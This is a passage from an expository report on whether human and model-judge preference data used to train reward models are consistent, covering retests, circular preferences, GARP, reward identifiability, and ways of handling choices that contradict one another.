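The formula assumes that an annotator who sees the same pair again will choose each answer with the same probability as before. As with any softmax choice, preferences can't form a circle, and the odds of choosing A over C must equal the odds of choosing A over B times the odds of choosing B over C. Rawat points out that this makes the model stricter than GARP.

Training does not test any of these assumptions. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50 percent chance of either choice in each pair. If people choose A 75 percent of the time, the reward gap is 1.1 whether they all lean towards A or half of them always choose A and the other half guess.

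### Four checks and the data they need

| Check | What it detects | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a pair after a delay | Answers that change although the question has not | The same person's choice on two dates |
| Reword the prompt or the instructions | Sensitivity to wording | Two versions with the same meaning |
| Swap the two answers | A habit of picking the first or the second | The same pair in both orders |
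| Collect closed triples | Circles | One person's choice on all three pairs among three answers |

It is best to run the checks in this order, because instability and order effects can both produce circles. Suppose an annotator picks the answer she likes better 80 percent of the time. She will agree with herself on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68$ percent of repeated pairs. If she compares three answers in pairs with the same error rate, her choices form a circle with probability

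$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \;+\; 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \;=\; 0.16 ,$$

although her taste has no circle in it. A coin-flipper would produce one in 25 percent of triples. Someone who always picks the first answer produces one whenever the screen shows A before B, B before C and C before A.

Few released data sets support any of these checks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Often the preferences don't come from a single person who could be tested. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but the preferences in their largest source were inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A later comment with a higher score counts as preferred to an earlier one, though perhaps no voter compared the two.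 Curation can also remove evidence of inconsistency. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or down-weights labels that form circles contradicting a trusted reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough for a reliable individual score. That seems optimistic, because with 20 repeats and a true agreement rate of 70 percent, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

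Developers have to ask annotators how they interpret the question, because repeating it will never reveal that an annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "kind".

### How stable human annotators are

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a proper retest. Ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs of answers to their own past questions, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time, the rate expected of the annotator with the 80 percent hit rate. They repeated their preference in 74 percent of cases where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 59 percent where they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, that difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. Not every failure to repeat a preference was a reversal, since people could also answer "about the same" the second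 time.

Annotators did better in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they rated how similar two answers were rather than choosing the one they preferred. The paper reports high stability when people rated the same pair again after a delay and in the opposite order. Because the test combined the two changes, it could not have shown which one caused any instability.

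In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave 10 annotators differently worded versions of the same instructions and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewording lowered agreement among people by 0.07 in their study and by about 0.1 in two earlier ones. Among language models that rate answers in place of people, the average drop was 0.52. The human figures measure agreement between people, not how often one person changed an answer.

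Without retests, researchers can easily mistake instability for a difference in values. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71 percent of the time. If these experts were no more stable than the people in the memory study, they could have disagreed this often even if they all had the same taste.

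### Similar prompts as accidental retests

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unplanned repeats in two data sets that record who gave each rating. In PRISM, people chat with language models and score the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators score prompts for harm from 0 to 100. A program turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers paired two prompts if the same annotator had rated both and their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

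By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent. In an appendix that uses a much wider pool of pairs, the PRISM rate is 55 percent.

Many of these pairs were not repeats of the same item. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical replies, so in about half the cases the annotator may have liked one reply better. Of those 65, 44 also came from the same model. Among these, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. But Ghafouri and colleagues describe PRISM scores as holistic ratings of whole conversations, and the rest of the conversation may have differed. The 44 pairs also can't be used to estimate how often annotators rescore the same item differently, because they include only pairs whose scores were far apart.

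The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher judged that four of them were not equivalent. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. The researcher expected people to rate the second prompt as more harmful. According to the classification in the appendix, 27 percent of the 392 comparisons on these four pairs differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. These make up about 106 of the 240 cases that the headline rate counts as "inconsistent", even though the annotators noticed a real difference between the prompts.

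The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. On these, 29 percent of the 281 comparisons differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. Two of the pairs show different patterns:

| | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Annotators more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

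For the app, individual ratings changed a lot between wordings but the changes cancelled out, which looks like instability. For the reactor, the group as a whole rated the first wording as more harmful, perhaps because it mentions ignoring alarms. This difference may come from the wording or from what the prompts ask for. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so we don't know how much scores would have changed without rewording.

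### What removing inconsistent annotators changed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the least consistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. They use another definition of inconsistency. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy, they divide the variance of the annotator's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random set of that annotator's scores. A high ratio counts as inconsistent, but an annotator also raises her ratio when she distinguishes mild questions from severe ones, for example by giving a mild privacy question 10 and a severe one 90.

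Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than annotators above it. If both halves gave equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

The researchers simulated each label as a majority vote by five annotators. Drawing the voters from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone flipped the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing them from the less consistent half flipped 11. The appendix does not derive the 18.6 percent from these counts. Keeping either half changes some labels, so one would also need to remove random halves to see how many flips are unrelated to consistency.

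### Circles in the choices of model judges

The 2026 evidence on transitivity comes mostly from model judges, which can compare every pair without getting tired. In a triple without a circle, exactly one answer beats both others. So if answer $i$ wins $s_i$ of its comparisons among $n$ answers, the number of circular triples is

$$\binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^n \binom{s_i}{2},$$

a formula given in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026). The judge in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compared all pairs among 80 texts, which contain 82,160 triples. Only 639 were circular, whereas coin flips would have produced about 20,500. Jahan and colleagues found violation rates from 4.7 percent for GPT-4o to 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5 on long answers.

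A low average rate of circular preferences can hide documents where they are common. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), model judges compared eight summaries of each document. Depending on the judge, 33 to 50 percent of documents had at least one circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the worst case, 30 percent of the triples were circular, more than coin flips would produce on average. Circles were most common where the summaries differed only subtly, so a test should include answers that differ only slightly.

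Some circular preferences arise because the order in which candidates are shown affects the judgement. In *FiRE* (2026), swapping the order of the two candidates changed more than 30 percent of model judgements of English-to-Chinese translations. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that models with a strong position bias are more likely to have circular preferences.

None of these numbers is about people. Jahan and colleagues ran their transitivity test on the model judges, not the 1.3 million human labels, and no comparable count for individual human annotators seems to have appeared in 2026.

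### Circles that belong to nobody

Pooled human labels can form a circle even if every annotator is consistent, as the mixture of commuters with different rankings did. If each annotator labels only one of the three pairs, none of them can contradict themselves. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this explanation to language models, whose repeated answers can look circular because they mix several consistent orderings. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices, the usual form of label, cannot identify the different types of annotator in a mixture, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

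Pooling people's labels can also hide instability in each person's choices. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), random halves of the human labels gave almost the same overall preferences, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966. A thousand people who each chose A with probability 0.6 every time they were asked would give similarly stable averages, but each would repeat their earlier choice only 52 percent of the time.

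### Reward models that allow circles

Some researchers respond by changing the reward model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, replace the difference in rewards with

$$s(i,j) = r_i - r_j + v_i^{\top} W v_j ,$$

where $v_i$ is a list of numbers describing answer $i$, and $W$ is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when $i$ and $j$ trade places. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is $\sigma(s(i,j))$.

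In two dimensions, we can picture each $v_i$ as an arrow of length 1 and take the last term as the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$. If A, B and C have equal rewards and point 120 degrees apart, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 0.87, which corresponds to winning 70 percent of the time.

An earlier design, the General Preference Model, has only this last term. In two dimensions, it can't represent a fourth answer that beats A, B and C. An arrow beats only the arrows in the half-circle ahead of it, and those three never fit in one half-circle. Huang and colleagues prove that more dimensions help, but no fixed number is enough for every cycle. Adding the ordinary reward solves the problem. If the fourth answer has a reward of 2 and the others have 0, its score against each is at least 1, so it wins at least 73 percent of the time.

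The combined design improved RewardBench 2 benchmark results by 1.23 percent with a small Gemma model. This is not evidence that people have circular preferences, because the gain was strongest for questions with several equally good answers, and the experiments that mixed circular preferences with a clear ranking used synthetic data. A model of this kind trained on pooled labels could also learn circular preferences that come from the mix of annotators or the order of the answers.

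### GARP and human ratings

Economists have used GARP to test language models' own choices, and Andrews proposes using it to evaluate behaviour without labelled answers. *GARP-EFM* (2026) uses it to improve foundation models, but with data on how people spend budgets. No one seems to have published a GARP-type test of individual people's ratings of model answers.

Human judgements of answers can be tested for circular preferences. A scale that includes "about the same" separates ties from strict preferences, so a researcher can look for circles with at least one strict step and score them with the Houtman-Maks index, which needs no prices. An annotator could compare all 28 pairs among eight answers, then repeat the comparisons a few days later with the order swapped for half the pairs. If her choices match in 68 percent of pairs, noise alone could make about nine of the 56 possible triples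 circular, so only a clearly higher number would point to a circular preference.

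## Decide what values to learn after the test

Whether a driver's records pass or fail the test, someone still has to decide what an automated car should learn from them. A pass means that at least one combination of goal and limits fits the records, but usually many fit equally well. If the records fail, no combination of the stated kind fits, though they may still contain evidence of what the driver wants.

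### What a pass leaves open

In the example for Afriat's theorem, a shopper bought 2 apples and 4 loaves at prices (1, 2), then 3 apples and 1 loaf at prices (2, 1). Her purchases satisfied GARP, but two utility functions that fit them ranked other bundles differently. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (Chambers and Echenique, 2022) proves that $x$ beats $y$ under every increasing, concave utility function that fits her purchases exactly when $x$ is a weighted average of bundles that her purchases rank at least as high as $x$ or $y$, with at least one bundle compared with $y$ and at least one ranking strict.

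When she bought 3 apples and 1 loaf, she could have afforded 1 apple and 5 loaves, and she strictly preferred her other purchase, 2 apples and 4 loaves, to both of those bundles. Every concave utility that fits her choices therefore ranks the bundle halfway between her purchases, 2.5 apples and 2.5 loaves, above 1 apple and 5 loaves, although she never bought either. A cautious program can learn the rankings shared by all these utilities and treat the rest as unknown.

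For behaviour over time, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly which rewards unlimited data would leave open. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. This changes the total for every plan from the same starting point by the same amount, so it can't affect which plan is best. If the person follows the softmax model, the data also leave open how the reward of an action divides among its possible outcomes. If the person is exactly optimal, the data leave open any change that keeps the best actions best.

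This ambiguity is harmless if the program will act in the environment where it observed the person, because all the rewards that fit softmax behaviour recommend the same policies there, but it can matter a great deal elsewhere. Suppose a driver gets stuck on half her winter trips over an icy shortcut, and those trips show that the shortcut is worth 0 to her on average. Getting through could be worth 10 and getting stuck −10, or the reverse. In summer she would get through 90 percent of the time, so the shortcut would be worth 8 under one reward and −8 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on the outcome, the data can fail to constrain an action's average reward at all wherever the probabilities of its outcomes have changed.

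Mistakes can reduce the ambiguity. If people always pick the better of two drives, their choices reveal only which drive is better. When people err as softmax predicts, the frequency of their errors also reveals how much better it is. But this extra information depends entirely on the assumed shape of the errors.

### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from errors

These results take the link between reward and behaviour as known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if it isn't. They call this link a planner. It turns a person's reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. If the commuter always takes the bridge, at least three pairs of planner and reward predict this perfectly:

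- She wants to cross the bridge and does what she wants.
- She wants to avoid the bridge and always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular and crosses the bridge regardless.

For any reward, some planner produces the demonstrator's behaviour. Observing her in more environments does not identify her reward, because each such pair of planner and reward can predict her behaviour in all of them. Likewise, GARP cannot distinguish a shopper who maximizes $U$ from one who minimizes $-U$, since both make the same choices.

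It is natural to hope that the sensible explanation is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue that this fails too:

1. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to compute the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. The three pairs above need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are close to the minimum.
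3. A sensible pair must also specify the person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. It is therefore probably longer.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite. The third step is an informal argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the theorem is false in some contrived programming languages.

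One reply is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists also split a single history of the world into laws and initial conditions, and similar tricks would produce strange splits that are just as short. A possible answer is that simplicity is enough for prediction in both physics and psychology, because prediction doesn't require the right split, but a system meant to help a person does require it, because the three commuters want different things.

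People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want, which they cannot have learned from behaviour alone. A system needs such assumptions too, for example that nobody wants to get stuck on ice. The anecdote about Schelling and the two encyclopedias showed the problem on a small scale, because the same choices implied opposite preferences under two reasonable models.

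A correctly inferred goal may still be a bad one. Andrews stresses that coherence does not restrict which objective a system pursues, so beliefs and goals that pass every test "could be terrible". For example, a driver who consistently tailgates would pass a coherence test.

### A failure does not single out the mistake

The commuter took the motorway over the bridge, the bridge over the village road, and the village road over the motorway. Dropping any one of these choices leaves a consistent ranking, but each ranking puts a different route first. The Houtman-Maks index treats the three repairs as equally good. There are several ways to proceed from here:

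| Response | Assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the offending choices | One can tell which choices were mistakes | Different criteria drop different choices |
| Weight people by consistency | Consistent people are better guides | People with simple rules gain influence |
| Model the error | The errors have the assumed shape | More data make a wrong answer look certain |
| Keep a set of candidate values | The person's losses stay within a known bound | The set is too large to guide action, or excludes the truth |
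| Ask people to reconsider | Second thoughts are closer to their values | People leave the conflict alone or misunderstand it |

Economists who exclude suspect choices call the ones they keep the welfare-relevant domain. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of identifying suspect choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The experiments studied aversion to small risks and a preference between two gambles that reverses when all the chances of winning shrink by the same factor.

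Checking whether people had misunderstood the task did not attribute either pattern to error. Using people's low confidence in their choices to identify mistakes suggested that the people *without* these patterns were making them. Testing for the same patterns in similar tasks without risk, where they are clearly errors, suggested that the patterns were mistakes. What people seem to want from a gamble therefore depends on how the researcher cleans the data.

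Bernheim and colleagues trust the check for misunderstandings most, although it missed many errors in the tasks without risk. Low confidence often meant only that people feared bad luck or found the options about equally good. The matching patterns largely disappeared among people who understood that there was no risk. A researcher could safely drop the commuter's Monday trip if the commuter hadn't known that the village road was open.

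Weighting people by consistency is easy to automate, but it can change whose values count. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 40 of 176 students kept all the money, a rule that can never violate GARP. Excluding the 18 students who violated GARP would raise the share who kept everything from 23 to 25 percent. The weights may also be unreliable. The supermarket study found no correlation between a person's scores in two settings, and Nitsch et al. (2022) call the prospects of current rationality measurements "sobering".

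### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

A slightly wrong model of how people choose can badly distort the inferred reward. Suppose a driver stops at a nearby café when a better one is 20 minutes further on. A program that assumes she discounts the future by 5 percent a minute infers that the better café is worth at most 2.8 times as much to her. If she actually discounts by 10 percent a minute, it could be worth up to 8.2 times as much. Skalse and Abate analysed such errors in general and found that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

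Softmax works especially badly when people repeat a mistake, because it assumes that errors are independent. A person who makes the same mistake every day therefore seems to want the result. For this reason, Armstrong and Mindermann consider softmax too strong an assumption for people, whose errors are often systematic.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues show that better data may not fix this. Their approach keeps every reward compatible with declared bounds on the demonstrators' losses. They construct cases in which the demonstrations and bounds identify the optimal behaviour as precisely as one likes, but the truly optimal policy still scores at least a fixed amount below the maximum under the reward that a softmax likelihood selects. Methods that learn from a ranking of the demonstrators can fail in the same way. Likelihood methods tend to give a high reward to whatever demonstrators do often,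 even if they do it badly.

Keeping a set avoids this error if the declared bounds are true. The program can then search for an action that is acceptable under every reward in the set. Without any bounds, the set contains every reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that no policy is then safe. For any policy, some reward makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Keep only the rankings that no choice contradicts

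In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a way to rank options without first modelling the errors. Option $x$ ranks above $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is also on the menu. If she has chosen each of them when the other was available, they stay unranked. Consider four mornings:

| Open routes | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Motorway, bridge | Motorway |
| Bridge, village road | Bridge |
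| Village road, motorway | Village road |
| All three | Motorway |

The driver never takes the bridge when the motorway is open, so the motorway ranks above the bridge. She never takes the village road when the bridge is open, so the bridge ranks above the village road. But when the motorway and the village road were both open, she sometimes took one and sometimes the other, so those two stay unranked relative to each other. A navigation system could recommend the motorway when all three are open, since nothing ranks above it. If the bridge closes, the system should offer both remaining routes.

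The ranking has no circle because on the fourth morning she chooses from a menu that contains every option in the circle, and any choice she makes from it contradicts one of the rankings. Without that morning, the ranking would repeat her circular choices.

Bernheim and Rangel's relation handles contradictory choices cautiously, but it counts an overlooked option as a rejected one. Under the limited-attention model, these choices would also fit someone who likes the village road best and overlooks it whenever the bridge is open. The relation would still rank the bridge above the village road.

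A single slip can also change the relation. If the commuter misses her turn once in a hundred mornings and ends up on the bridge, the motorway no longer ranks above the bridge. Researchers can exclude that morning from the welfare-relevant domain, but then they again have to decide which choices were mistakes.

### Ask people which choice they would change

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people make that decision themselves. Their 110 participants, mostly students, first saw six rules of consistent choice and decided whether each rule should make choices for them. They also saw the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". About 85 percent wanted each rule, and about 10 percent wanted its opposite.

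The participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, they saw each conflict on one screen and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither, with real money at stake:

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
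|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity (no circles) | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The rule about irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to also pick A from A and B. Expected utility requires independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery must not reverse a preference between them.

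Some of the revisions may reflect a general willingness to follow rules, because people changed their choices in a fifth of cases even to fit an absurd rule. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data separately for each rule and found that participants revised significantly more often for the sensible rule than for its opposite only with the rules on transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

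Bayle and colleagues then tested the irrelevant alternatives rule on 451 new people online. Those who had endorsed the rule and broken it corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. The difference is clear, but most violations remained. Half the participants had also endorsed the opposite rule, so many may not have understood the question.

By contrast, Humphrey and Kruse found that people often stand by choices that break independence after hearing the arguments for it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts their results with Nielsen and Rehbeck's, and notes that critics argue Nielsen and Rehbeck's design may overstate how much authority people give the rules. People may stand by these choices because they reject independence, or because they find it too complicated to see what they have violated.

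People seem willing to correct some violations of the rules behind a stable preference, but there is little evidence that they want to obey the additional rule behind expected utility. A constrained decision process assumes all of these rules. If a driver chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, it is reasonable to show her the conflict and ask which choice she would change. But if her choices only violate expected utility, correcting them may replace her attitude to risk with the researcher's.

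### Limits learned from a driver who has none

Constraint inference always returns a limit, even if the driver has no fixed one. Suppose a driver in a hurry stays 15 metres behind the car ahead on some days and 40 metres on others, in the same conditions. If closer following saves time, no fixed minimum distance explains both. What a program learns then depends on how it handles the conflict:

- If it must allow everything she did, the minimum is 15 metres. This is too loose for the days when she keeps 40.
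- If it saw only her cautious days, the minimum is 40 metres. This is too strict for the days when she follows closely.
- If it discards the closest 10 percent of drives as errors, the answer depends on how common they are. With 9 percent close drives the minimum is 40 metres, and with 11 percent it is 15.
- If it fits a limit on the average, and half her drives are close, it permits close following half the time. A car that wants to arrive early will then follow closely wherever this saves most time, which may be where she is most careful.

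Lindner and colleagues' set of safe policies would also allow every mixture of the two distances. More recordings would not determine which distance to use, because the driver has no single minimum distance to estimate.

Adopting the strictest limit can cause other dangers, as when the program in the 2022 benchmark drove off the road to keep a long gap. It is better to report both distances and look for a difference between the days. If the driver keeps 40 metres only when she has a passenger, one can test on new drives whether a limit that depends on passengers fits.

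### Whether values are preferences at all

All of these responses assume that the person has a preference to find. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research from 1964 in which people answered the same political questions months apart. On several issues, their two answers were barely related. Many respondents may have had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Other people construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. If someone chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues think it can be reasonable to learn a weak preference for A. But if she has no view at all, there are no values to learn from her answers.

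A person can also have firm values that do not form a single ranking of options. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who takes an apple from a basket of two but leaves the last one out of politeness. Adding a second apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, although the guest's manners have not changed. The guest treats "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options, but a record of the basket's contents does not distinguish them.

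One person's values can also conflict. The commuter who took whichever route was better on two of speed, cost and comfort made circular choices, even though each of the three rankings was stable. A program that dropped a choice to break the circle would learn a single ranking of the routes and miss the three values behind the choices.

Roles raise a similar problem. Andrews recommends giving an AI system one role for each set of questions and testing consistency within that role, because it isn't clear that judgements should agree across roles. The same may be true of a person who drives an ambulance at work and a family car at home.

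There are also good reasons to keep preferences as the measure. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove someone's criteria wrong if she understood the options and chose the best one by those criteria. Anyone who replaces a person's preferences with her "real" values risks imposing their own. A system that has to pick a route must also weigh speed against comfort, and the person's own trade-offs are an obvious starting point. Circular choices also don't always reflect rich values, since many people in the revision experiment corrected theirs when they saw them.

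Any inconsistency can also be explained away by assuming that the person has several values or roles. If each choice may belong to a new role, no record could contradict the hypothesis, by the same two-line proof as for freely varying constraints. The researcher should therefore name the roles before collecting the data, and collect enough choices in each role for a contradiction to be possible. If the ambulance driver is consistent in each vehicle but not across them, the system should learn two sets of limits and check which vehicle she is driving.
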